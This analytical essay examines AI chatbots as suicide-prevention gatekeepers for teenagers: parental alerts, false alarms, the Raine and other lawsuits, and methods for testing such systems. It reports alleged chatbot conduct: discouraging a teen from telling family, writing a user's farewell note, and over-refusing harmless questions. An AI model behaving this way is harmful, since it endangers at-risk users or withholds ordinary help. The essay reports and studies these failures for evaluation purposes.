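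The companies make stronger claims. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports GoGuardian's claim that counties using its monitoring product, Beacon, have 26% lower youth suicide rates. In the small town of Neosho, Missouri, an average of two students a year died by suicide before the district adopted Beacon, and GoGuardian credits the product with reducing that number to zero.

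Neither figure is good evidence. Counties that buy such software may differ from others in wealth or in their mental health services. At the national rate, a group of about 21,000 people aged 15 to 19 would have two deaths a year. Neosho has far fewer people that age, so its earlier toll was exceptionally high and would probably have fallen even without the software.

A chatbot company has some advantages over a school. The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) points out that school software may not be able to tell an academic search about Sylvia Plath, a poet who died by suicide, from a personal one. A chatbot company's software can use the whole conversation, and the chatbot can ask the student what they meant.

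### Unsafe homes and crowded services

A parental alert can do the most damage when the parent is part of the problem. A violent father may punish his daughter for talking about the family. A teenager whose parents would reject them for being gay or transgender may have to explain why they were upset. OpenAI leaves the conversation out of its alerts, which helps, but a parent can still demand to see the teenager's phone.

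No one knows how often alerts lead to abuse or force a young person to come out. But LGBTQ people, and transgender youth in particular, have a higher suicide risk than average, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. Even a perfect suicide detector will therefore flag LGBTQ teenagers more often than other teenagers.

In such a home, even a correct alert may do more harm than good. If it does, *B* is negative, and no level of certainty justifies telling that parent.

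Unsafe homes can account for much of the average harm from false alerts even if they are uncommon. Suppose a false alert does 20 units of harm in 95% of families and 620 units in the other 5%. The average is then 50, as in the table, and more than half of it comes from the 5%. If teenagers in those families could name a safer adult in advance, and a false alert to that adult also did 20 units of harm, the threshold for an alert would fall from 20% to about 9%. The less accurate detector, whose flags are right 12% of the time, would then be accurate enough. Letting teenagers choose who hears about a crisis could allow a company to send more alerts, including to the families of teenagers who have nothing to fear at home.

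False alarms also take help away from others. If all 9,985 wrongly flagged teenagers had a linked parent and one parent in ten went to an emergency department, hospitals would see about 1,000 unneeded visits a week for every million teenage users. Wynants and colleagues note that false positives do more harm where patients wait a long time for specialist care, because they delay treatment for people who need it. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote RAND's 2023 report on school monitoring, says in Newsday that more alerts do not improve suicide prevention if a school has too few counsellors. Parents who have had three false alerts may also take the fourth less seriously.

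### Teenagers who stop confiding

Alerts can also discourage teenagers from saying anything a detector could flag. If alerts led one in five of the 1,500 teenagers at risk to stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, the detector would flag 1,080 of the remaining 1,200. Its measured sensitivity would still be 90%, but it would reach only 72% of the teenagers at risk. The company would lose 270 cases it used to find, more than the 150 it missed before, and its test results would not show the loss. The 300 who went quiet would also no longer get a hotline suggestion or help with telling someone.

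Nobody has measured how large this effect is. The most direct evidence comes from personal accounts. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal quotes a reader who had lost a partner to suicide and described being able to tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, without anyone calling the police or raising an alert, as essential to surviving. Another reader stopped confiding in family members after they called the police. These readers appear to be adults, and people with strong feelings about the subject are the most likely to write in.

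Privacy organisations make the same argument about schools. Student Privacy Compass warns that students may avoid school devices because they fear officials are watching or the system will flag them. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against surveillance, says monitoring affects even what students dare to search for at home. It's reasonable to expect the same of chatbots, since many adults already hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians to avoid involuntary treatment. But a fifth is only a guess, and the effect could be much smaller if most teenagers forget about the alerts or are relieved that someone will find out.

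A company could measure this by introducing alerts for a random subset of linked accounts first, then comparing how often teenagers with and without alerts mention suicidal thoughts. The comparison should cover everything they write, not just the conversations the detector flags.

### Is an unneeded conversation a small price for a life?

Many people who run these systems think false alarms are worth it. When OpenAI launched parental alerts, it said it might sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but that acting was better than staying silent. Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, has defended monitoring as a trade-off for the greater good. A counsellor in the Vancouver district values even false alarms because they let her meet students she might not otherwise have met.

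The counsellor is right about her own part of the process. A friendly conversation with a trained adult does a student little harm and may help even if the alert was wrong. The same is true when a chatbot asks about suicide or mentions a hotline, as long as it doesn't do so every week. The threshold for these actions should be very low.

The argument is weaker for parental alerts, because a typical true alert does not save a life. Suppose, generously, that every teenager who dies by suicide in a given week has shown signs of it to the chatbot, the detector flags 90% of them, and alerting a parent saves a quarter of those flagged. Among a million users aged 15 to 19, alerts would prevent about 0.4 deaths a week. There would be roughly 25,000 false alerts per death prevented at 99% specificity, or 2,500 at 99.9%.

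Many people would accept 2,500 awkward family conversations to prevent one death, and some would accept 25,000. Alerts would also prevent some attempts, which are several hundred times as common as deaths. But some false alerts have worse consequences than an awkward conversation. If one in 100 led to violence at home, a police visit or an involuntary examination, there would be about 250 of these events for each death prevented at the lower specificity and 25 at the higher one. The case for parental alerts therefore depends on an accurate detector and a safe adult to receive the alerts.

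The argument fails for police visits, except as a last resort, because a false alarm is then much worse than an unneeded conversation.

### Asking before alerting

A company can look into a flag before deciding whether to ignore it or alert a parent. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to doctors who can order another test, which gives two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, treats the patient straight away above the higher one, and orders the test in between. For a chatbot, the obvious test is to ask the teenager directly about suicide, which takes little effort and appears to be safe.

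Suppose the chatbot asks all 11,335 teenagers flagged at 99% specificity. Suppose also that 60% of those at risk say yes, and 2% of the others do too, perhaps as a joke or because they misunderstood.

| Answer | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 810 | about 200 | 80% |
| No | 540 | about 9,785 | 5% |

Teenagers who say yes have a probability of being at risk well above the illustrative 20% threshold for alerting a parent. The probability for those who say no is below that threshold, but it is still about 35 times the average user's and well above the 1% threshold for suggesting a hotline, so the chatbot should tell them where to find help and keep checking for later signs of risk.

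With the values of *H* and *B* used above, alerting the parents of everyone flagged would do more harm than good. The benefit would outweigh the harm if only the parents of teenagers who said yes were alerted, but 540 teenagers at risk would say no, and their parents would not be alerted. Human reviewers could find some of these teenagers by reading the rest of the conversation.

The 60% is an assumption too, and it would probably fall once teenagers learned that saying yes could lead to an alert. They would have less reason to lie if they had already chosen an adult they trust to receive the alert.

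## What missed cases and false reassurance cost

Any detector will miss some teenagers at risk, and some of those it flags will deny being at risk when the chatbot asks. If nobody relies on the chatbot, a missed teenager is roughly where they would have been without it. A miss does more damage when someone takes it to mean the teenager is safe. The teenager may decide that the chatbot is enough help and tell no one else, or a parent who has received no alert may not ask if anything is wrong. A school or regulator may count the feature as protection and let human support shrink.

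### What the two sides say about Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork seven months earlier and came to confide in it, including about suicidal thoughts. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), said that he and his wife had not known their son was suicidal and had believed ChatGPT was a study tool. They found the conversations about a week after his death.

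The parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The table takes their side from the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, and from the father's written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025). OpenAI's side comes from its November 2025 court filing, as described in Claims Journal (2025).

| | The family | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referrals | ChatGPT often gave no crisis resources, and its warnings eventually stopped | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
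| Other people | ChatGPT drew him away from his family and discouraged him from letting them find out | He told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, who ignored him |
| His death | It was avoidable and resulted from OpenAI's design choices | ChatGPT did not cause it, and he had shown several risk factors for years |

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

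The two sides agree on more than the table suggests. Both say Adam told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, and both quote him as saying they began years before he used it (at about age 11, according to the complaint). If his account is right, ChatGPT did not start them. The conversations could still have increased the danger in his last months, and the court has to decide whether they did.

The number of referrals is also in dispute. The Washington Post analysed account data from the family's lawyers and counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's higher figure may include suggestions to talk to someone he trusted. Naming a source of help is only the first of the five steps in a referral, so even a hundred referrals are poor evidence of good gatekeeping, though they may help OpenAI's legal defence. If Adam did say that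 people had ignored him, a good gatekeeper would have helped him try a different adult.

The main failure seems to have been in responding to warnings rather than detecting them. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet nobody contacted the family, and OpenAI introduced parental alerts only five months after Adam's death. The complaint also alleges that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, a system that judged each item separately could have missed the most urgent one after months of warnings.

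### Other young users, and the lawsuits in late 2026

The Raine case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion that led to it. The motion discussed eight cases, five of which involved deaths. Two of the people who died were minors (Adam and a 17-year-old named Lacey), and the others were 23, 26 and 48.

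The proceeding had grown to about two dozen lawsuits by July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). It is still at an early stage and could last for years. The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026).

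One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him over three months into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is one side's account, and a teenager can hide distress from family and police.

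Other companies face similar claims. The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reports that Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell died, testified at the same Senate hearing as Matthew Raine. She had sued Character.AI, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle, which leaves the factual dispute undecided.

The number of cases can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. Roughly 14,000 people die by suicide worldwide each week, and about one person in nine uses ChatGPT each week. If users died by suicide at the average rate, about 1,500 of them would die each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. In testimony, Raine cites the same number as an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and argues that the company knows who these people are. But anyone could get about the same number from population statistics, so it doesn't imply that OpenAI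 has identified them. Even a small effect would matter, since a 1% change in risk would mean about 15 more or fewer deaths a week.

### Sophie Rottenberg, who told only a chatbot

The clearest example of a disclosure that went no further involves an adult. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in the preceding months she told her parents about poor sleep and anxiety, and later used the word depression. She told ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry, that she was suicidal, but did not tell her parents, her best friend or her human therapist. Her parents learned of this months after her death, when the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation.

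ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie, and nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her parents have not sued. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to others. But WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* quotes her as saying the family can't know whether Sophie would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person.

This case differs from most of those in the national data because Sophie already had a therapist, so she did not have to join a waiting list or get a parent's consent. She needed her therapist to know what she had told the chatbot, and the chatbot could have offered to help her write two sentences to the therapist. Calling the chatbot a therapist may also have made this gap harder to notice, since someone who talks to "Harry" every night can feel that they are already in treatment.

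### Does a chatbot replace people or lead to them?

Matthew Raine wants ChatGPT not to discuss self-harm with minors, because he says these conversations come "at the expense of real humans who could intervene". That is true when a teenager would otherwise have told a friend, but not when the teenager would have told nobody. Surveys so far show little about how many teenagers are in each position.

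Most surveys measure how many young people use chatbots, not whether they confide in chatbots instead of people. The Public's Radio cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, but that figure counts a teenager who tried one once out of curiosity the same as one who has stopped talking to friends. RAND's survey comes closer, since most of the young people who had sought a chatbot's advice had told nobody they had done so. Even so, they may still have told someone about their distress.

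The same research found that chatbot users saw physicians more than non-users did, whereas we might expect them to do so less if chatbots mainly replaced professionals. But distress leads people to use both, so this pattern could appear even if each chatbot conversation made the next appointment a little less likely. We also can't tell from the rise in use that RAND found whether the new users began to confide less in anyone else.

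Studies that follow users over time could better show whether people gradually stop calling friends, but those on companionship have mostly measured other outcomes. Wei (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness over one week. That is a benefit, but a week is too short to reveal a gradual loss of contact, and feeling less lonely could even make someone less likely to call friends.

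Even a study that followed the same teenagers for a year would have trouble separating cause from effect. If those who confided in a chatbot in the autumn had fewer close friends by the spring, the chatbot might have displaced the friends, or the teenagers might have turned to it because their friendships were already failing. Surveys of current users also leave out people who stopped using the chatbot and people who died.

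Adolescents' suicidal ideation and attempts continued to decline in SAMHSA's data while chatbots spread, which makes a very large harmful effect unlikely. Chatbots could still have caused moderate harm that other improvements outweighed, or they could have helped.

### When the alternative is telling nobody

Supporters of chatbots can reply that critics are unfair to compare them with an attentive parent or counsellor, because many suicidal teenagers would otherwise have told no one. The UK records from before ChatGPT partly support this, since many of the young people who died had never reached a specialist service. But some of these young people had voiced suicidal ideas, so they had not all kept silent.

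Suppose 100 suicidal teenagers confide in a chatbot, of whom 70 would otherwise have told nobody and 30 would have told a person. If the chatbot persuades one in ten of the 70 to tell someone, 7 more teenagers reach a person. The chatbot cancels that gain if it leads 7 of the other 30, or 23%, to tell no one else. So a chatbot can reduce human contact overall even if most of the teenagers who use it would otherwise have told nobody. A more persuasive chatbot is much less likely to do so, because persuading three in ten of the 70 would lead 21 more teenagers to tell someone.

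The comparison with silence also fits some cases better than others. It fits Sophie Rottenberg fairly well, because she hid her suicidal thoughts from several people close to her. It fits Adam Raine poorly. His family says he wanted a relative to notice, and OpenAI says he told people who ignored him, so on either account he was trying to reach someone. Mathias Habib's family alleges that the conversations came before his crisis. If so, he would have had nothing to disclose without them.

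The argument is a good reason for a chatbot to keep talking to a teenager who mentions suicide, but a weak one for a company to settle for naming a hotline, because the company could also build a chatbot that does more to bring in another person. NPR quotes Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, as saying that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

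### What silence should tell a parent

Torney and Radesky warn that alerts may give parents "a false sense of safety" if they fail too often or arrive too slowly. How much not getting an alert should reassure a parent depends on how often the system sends one when something is wrong.

Let *p* be the parent's estimate, before considering alerts, that their child is suicidal. Let *Se* be the system's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. Then:

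risk after no alert = *p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

The numerator is the number of suicidal teenagers the system misses, and the denominator is the number of all teenagers whose parents hear nothing from the system, including those who are well.

For a parent, sensitivity is the chance that they will read an alert in time if their teenager is suicidal. Suppose a mother has linked her ChatGPT account to her son's. He has stopped seeing his friends, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that he is suicidal. Suppose also that 30% of suicidal teenagers would write about it to ChatGPT, software and reviewers would catch 60% of those who did, and 90% of parents would read the alert in time. The sensitivity is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 16%. These figures are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.

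Among 1,000 families in her position, 100 have a suicidal teenager, and 84 of those get no alert. If 1% of the other 900 families get a false alert, 891 get none. When she gets no alert, her estimate of the risk should therefore fall only slightly, from 10% to 8.6% (84 out of 975). If she wrongly believed that alerts catch 90% of suicidal teenagers, she would put the risk at 1.1%, about an eighth of the true figure.

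Months without an alert would give parents little more reason to feel reassured. In this example, 70 of the 100 suicidal teenagers never write about suicide to ChatGPT, so the software could not find them however much it improved. Even if it eventually caught all the others and never raised a false alarm, 70 of the 970 families who received no alert, or 7%, would still have a suicidal child. Parents would also receive no alert if the teenager used ChatGPT logged out, if the account was unlinked or registered with a false age, or if the alerts failed, as they did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

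The mother should ask her son directly, as she should have before she linked the accounts. Asking takes little effort and appears safe, so it is worth doing whether the probability is 10%, 8.6% or 7%.

Alerts could do more harm than good if enough parents decide not to ask because they got no alert. Suppose 40 of every 100 parents of suicidal teenagers would ask without any alert. The 16 alerts would then inform about 10 parents who would not otherwise have asked. About 34 of the 84 parents who get no alert would have asked before the feature existed. If more than three in ten of those 34 now decided not to, fewer parents would find out than before. Nobody has measured how parents react to getting no alert, but a company can reduce this risk by telling them plainly, when they link the accounts, that their child may be at risk even if no alert comes.

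Adam Raine's parents had no alerts to rely on. They were reassured by what they thought the product was, which is probably more common.

### What schools and regulators may count as protection

A school district short of money could make the same mistake for thousands of students, though so far this is more a risk to plan for than a documented result. In a school of 1,000 students, about 100 seriously consider suicide in a year. Suppose two counsellors together help 40 of those students, and the district cuts one post because ChatGPT now alerts parents. If the remaining counsellor helps 20, alerts would have to reach another 20 to make up the loss. In the earlier example, with one in five teenagers linked to a parent, only 9 in 100 suicidal teenagers had a parent who read an alert in time. Some of those parents would then call the school to ask for the remaining counsellor's help.

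High accuracy figures can encourage such decisions. The Raine complaint cites OpenAI documentation that puts the accuracy of its self-harm detection at up to 99.8%. OpenAI also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If accuracy means the share of messages classified correctly, software that flagged nothing would score higher, at about 99.95%, while missing every message that contained those signs.

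Regulators have become more sceptical. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had made unfounded safety claims, including to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls. These too are allegations, and OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment while the courts establish the facts.

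A regulator can avoid false reassurance by asking for results instead of a list of features. Torney and Radesky want to know how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. Even good results would leave out teenagers who never wrote anything the software could detect, so schools still need adults that students are willing to confide in.

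## How to test a chatbot gatekeeper before and after release

A company can test a chatbot gatekeeper in five stages, starting with cheap checks that put nobody at risk and ending with counts of suicide attempts and deaths. It can finish the first two stages before release and should repeat the first three whenever it updates the model, since an update can change how often the chatbot asks questions or names a hotline.

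| Stage | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Labelled messages | The software recognises risk in text that clinicians have labelled | Whether the chatbot replies well |
| 2. Simulated users | The chatbot asks about suicide and recommends help over a long conversation | Whether real teenagers would respond in the same way |
| 3. Outside tests of the live product | Age settings, crisis banners and alerts work, and how quickly | Whether anyone acts on them |
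| 4. Randomised comparison of designs | One design leads more teenagers to a human helper | Whether that help prevents attempts |
| 5. Linked health and death records | Fewer users attempt suicide or die | Which part of the design made the difference |

### Labelled messages

Clinicians first label a large set of messages as showing possible suicide risk or not, and the company checks how well its detector reproduces the labels. The company should report sensitivity and specificity separately for younger and older teenagers, for each language, and for explicit and indirect messages. A single average could hide the fact that a detector finds nearly every explicit message in English but misses most indirect ones in Spanish.

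Each group needs enough messages for a precise estimate. If a detector finds 90% of 400 at-risk messages, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If it finds 90% of 30 messages in which 13-year-olds hint at risk in Spanish, the margin is about 11 points. Measuring specificity takes thousands of harmless messages, because the test has to distinguish a detector that wrongly flags about 10 in 1,000 (99% specificity) from one that wrongly flags about 1 in 1,000 (99.9%). The harmless messages should include song lyrics, history essays and jokes about dying of boredom.

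At least two clinicians should label each message independently. If they agree on only 80% of the indirect messages, a detector's 95% score on those messages means little, because the other 20% have no settled label.

A test also has to penalise excessive caution, because a teenager who can't get a plain answer to a harmless question may not bring up a harder one. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the 30 questions from McBain's study to Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, and to three GPT-5 models. Ash answered directly 11% of the time and the GPT-5 models 54%, and in their summary the researchers cite this difference as evidence that Ash produces less harmful content. But when the questions carried very little risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, the GPT-5 models always answered directly, while Ash did so only about 5%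 of the time.

### Simulated users

Testing how a gatekeeper handles a conversation requires a conversation partner. In the New York trial of role play, an actor played a distressed teenager and raters scored the videos. Few evaluations of human gatekeepers test conversations this way. Putri, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and evaluation underpinning the implementation of suicide prevention training*, reviewed 28 papers and found that surveys were the main evaluation method. *Performing Arts in Suicide Prevention Strategies* found 14 studies of gatekeeper programs with role play, which mostly measured trainees' knowledge and how skilled they felt.

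For a chatbot, a second language model can take the actor's place. It can hold hundreds of long conversations overnight, and the developer can repeat them after every update. The best-documented open test of this kind is VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health. The current version, described by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, works as follows:

1. A language model plays 100 invented people. Of these, 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. They also differ in age, isolation, history and how openly they disclose.
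2. Each has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. The simulated user may leave early if the chatbot stops being useful.
3. Another model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, with the most serious failures first.
4. The judge rates five things: whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. Each gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

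A full run costs about $220, so cost is not a good reason to skip it. It produces a grid of 20 percentages, one for each combination of task and rating. The grid makes it easier to see what needs fixing, though models are harder to rank this way.

Bentley (2026) checked an earlier version against human judgement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, giving 270 ratings per task. The table shows how often the clinicians saw a failure with high potential for harm.

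| Failure | Share of ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Did not recognise or respond to signs of risk | 1.5% |
| Did not confirm whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe | 53.3% |
| Did not name a specific crisis service open at all hours | 15.2% |
| Did not address what might stop the user from seeking help | 11.5% |
| Did not encourage both professional help and support from a trusted person | 10.4% |

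The chatbots almost always detected the risk, but in about half of the ratings they failed to ask about it properly. A test that scored only detection, or only harmful content, would have missed their most common failure as gatekeepers. Newer models have replaced these three, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging current products.

The clinicians agreed fairly well. They disagreed in 17% of paired ratings, whereas random ratings in the same proportions would disagree about 72% of the time. One minus the ratio of these rates, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An AI judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. But when that majority saw high potential for harm, the four AI judges Bentley tried agreed only 77% to 85% of the time. Clinicians should therefore still read a sample of the conversations that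 the judge passes.

The simulated users are the weaker part of the test. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication at an average of 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their level of disclosure matched their instructions in only 37% of ratings, so the test may include too few of the guarded users who are hardest to help. None of the simulated users were under 18. apgard's youth wellbeing benchmark, which has 1,380 scenarios, runs models both in their default state and with instructions suited to a child. A test for teenagers should do the same.

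According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic helped Transluce make its simulated users more realistic by scanning real chats and sending it anonymised patterns instead of the conversations. Transluce found that newer models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in the same response, such as urging a user to seek support while writing that user's farewell note. Judges should therefore score the two separately, so that credit for giving a hotline number doesn't offset the penalty for writing the note.

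An average over a whole conversation can also hide a decline. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of risk. Scoring the early, middle and late parts separately would show such a decline.

Developers can also train a model to pass the test. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its 100 characters are public. Spring Health, which wrote the test, reports that its own AI's score rose from 76 to 82 after improvements. That may reflect real progress, but an outside body should keep a second set of characters secret and run the test itself.

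### The live product

Most automated tests send text straight to the model, whereas teenagers use an app with age settings, stored memories, crisis banners and alerts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences in how chatbots handle delusions when tested directly and through the app. VERA-MH, one such automated test, scores only the model's text and treats each conversation as the user's first. Someone therefore has to test the finished app, preferably someone the company does not pay.

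Testers should create accounts that differ in only one respect. The Youth AI Safety Institute's accounts differed in several, which made it hard to explain why alerts were missing. Testers should also run tests at different hours, since a review team may be slower at three in the morning. They should record the time of each message and alert.

A good result is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If alerts arrive within an hour in two tests out of two, the true success rate could be as low as 22%. It takes 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%, because a system that worked exactly 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a run (0.9²⁹).

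Tests that use invented crises can take reviewers' time away from real ones, so the company and the testers should agree on a maximum number of tests without identifying the test accounts. Tests of direct handoffs should go to a test line instead of a working crisis counsellor.

Someone has to review real conversations to learn how often the product misses real teenagers, because invented accounts can't show this. Stamatis and her colleagues examined 20,000 conversations from Ash users who had agreed to the review. Clinicians found three mentions of self-harm where the user received no crisis resources, but no cases of suicide risk where that happened.

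The result is encouraging, but it gives only a minimum number of misses. The clinicians read only conversations that an AI judge had flagged and Ash's own classifier had not, so they would not have seen any case that both missed. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Clinicians would also need to read some unflagged conversations, but very few of these are misses. In the earlier example of a million teenagers, the detector missed 150 of those at risk and left about 989,000 unflagged. Clinicians would have to review the conversations of about 66,000 randomly chosen unflagged users to find ten of those 150. A more efficient approach is to review many conversations that scored just below the threshold and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates.

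### Comparing designs by random assignment

Once the product works as intended, a company can test which version leads more teenagers to contact a human helper. When a teenager shows signs of risk, the software could randomly choose between naming a crisis line, asking what stands in the way of seeking help, and offering a direct handoff. The main outcome should be whether the teenager contacts a parent, teacher, doctor, crisis counsellor or other human helper within, say, seven days. It should count all of these people because a design that only shifts teenagers from their parents to a hotline doesn't increase the number who reach someone.

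Clicks and intentions are poor substitutes for measuring whether users actually contact someone for help. The protocol for *A school-based health promotion programme to increase help-seeking* bases its sample size on reported visits to a doctor. In its pilot, the share of students who reported a visit rose from 0.6% to 7.0% after doctors gave a presentation at their school. A crisis service can confirm that a counsellor answered, but for most other contacts the company has to ask users. It should ask every group in the same way and count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the offer.

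The comparison would show which design works better, but not how much the contact helps. Only a quarter of the suicidal pupils referred in SEYLE went on to use professional services, and a chatbot could likewise increase first contacts that don't lead to further care.

### Sample sizes for contact, attempts and deaths

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. This chance is called the power of the trial. If *p*₁ is the share of people with the outcome in one group and *p*₂ the share in the other, the number needed in each group is about:

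*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If a yearly attempt rate of 1.5%, close to the rate in SEYLE's control schools, falls by 20%, *p*₁ is 0.015 and *p*₂ is 0.012. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.02663 / 0.000009, or about 23,000 people.

| Outcome | First group | Second group | Needed per group |
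| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with a crisis service | 16.1% | 20.5% | 1,200 people |
| Suicide attempt within a year | 1.5% | 1.2% | 23,000 people |
| Death by suicide | 10 per 100,000 a year | 8 per 100,000 a year | 3.5 million person-years |

The first row uses the cautious estimates from the Koko trial. Each week, roughly 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If one in 500 of them were a teenager who joined such a trial, it could enrol enough people in a week.

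The trials in the last two rows differ greatly in size, but each should record about 630 events in total. A trial's power depends mainly on how many events it records, so a trial of deaths, which are rarer than attempts, needs many more participants. The three American trials of Sources of Strength covered about 41,000 student-years combined, and a trial of deaths would need roughly 170 times as many.

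Some people will also leave the study. In *The Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE) Randomized Controlled Trial* (Carli, Wasserman and colleagues, 2013), 79.4% of pupils took part in the 12-month follow-up. At that rate, a trial measuring suicide attempts would have to enroll about 29,000 people per group. Using health records would avoid this loss but miss untreated attempts. If only one in three attempts led to a hospital visit, the recorded rate would be 0.5%, and the trial would need about 70,000 people per group.

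#### A smaller effect across the whole platform

A 20% fall among all teenage users is optimistic, because a chatbot can help only those who reveal something to it. If 30% of the teenagers who would attempt suicide revealed something to the chatbot, and the new design prevented a fifth of their attempts, the overall fall would be 6%. Detecting a 6% fall would take about 280,000 people per group for attempts and 42 million person-years per group for deaths.

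A company could instead assign only the teenagers its software has flagged to the trial groups. If 15% of them would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, which is a guess, a trial with about 2,000 per group could detect a 20% fall in that rate. This works for features that begin after the flag, such as a new way to offer a handoff, but not for parental alerts that teenagers know about in advance. Knowing about the alerts may change what teenagers write, and therefore whom the software flags. To test those alerts, the company has to assign accounts before any crisis and track outcomes for all of them.

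### Why assigning whole schools takes more students

Students at one school share teachers, neighbourhoods and friends, so 300 students there provide less information than 300 from different places. Researchers who assign whole schools multiply the sample by a "design effect" to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of students per school, and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between schools. The trial protocol *The Sources of Strength Australia Project* assumes 300 students per school and a *ρ* of 0.04, which gives 1 + 299 × 0.04, or 12.96. If students were assigned individually, the trial would need about 144 per group to detect the expected difference in questionnaire scores. Multiplying 144 by 12.96 and allowing for 20% dropout gives about 2,300, close to the trial's target of 2,400 per group.

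The table applies the same calculation to attempts, again with 300 students per school.

| *ρ* | Design effect | Students per group | Schools per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 23,000 | 77 |
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 30,000 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 93,000 | 309 |
| 0.04 | 13.0 | 301,000 | 1,003 |

A *ρ* of 0.04 is reasonable for attitudes but too high for attempts. For a rare event, *ρ* is roughly *k*²*p*, where *p* is the average rate and *k* is the standard deviation of the schools' true rates divided by that average. If schools' attempt rates typically differ from the average by 26%, then *k* is 0.26 and *ρ* is about 0.001. Even with this lower *ρ*, a trial would need about 200 schools in total, more than SEYLE's 168, and all 300 students at each would have to take part.

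Recruiting fewer students from each school lowers the design effect but requires more schools. With SEYLE's average of 66 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.001, a trial would need only about 25,000 students per group, but from about 375 schools. Differences in school size also increase the required sample size. *Evaluation of a multimodal school-based depression and suicide prevention program*, which describes a Dutch trial, includes this adjustment in its calculation.

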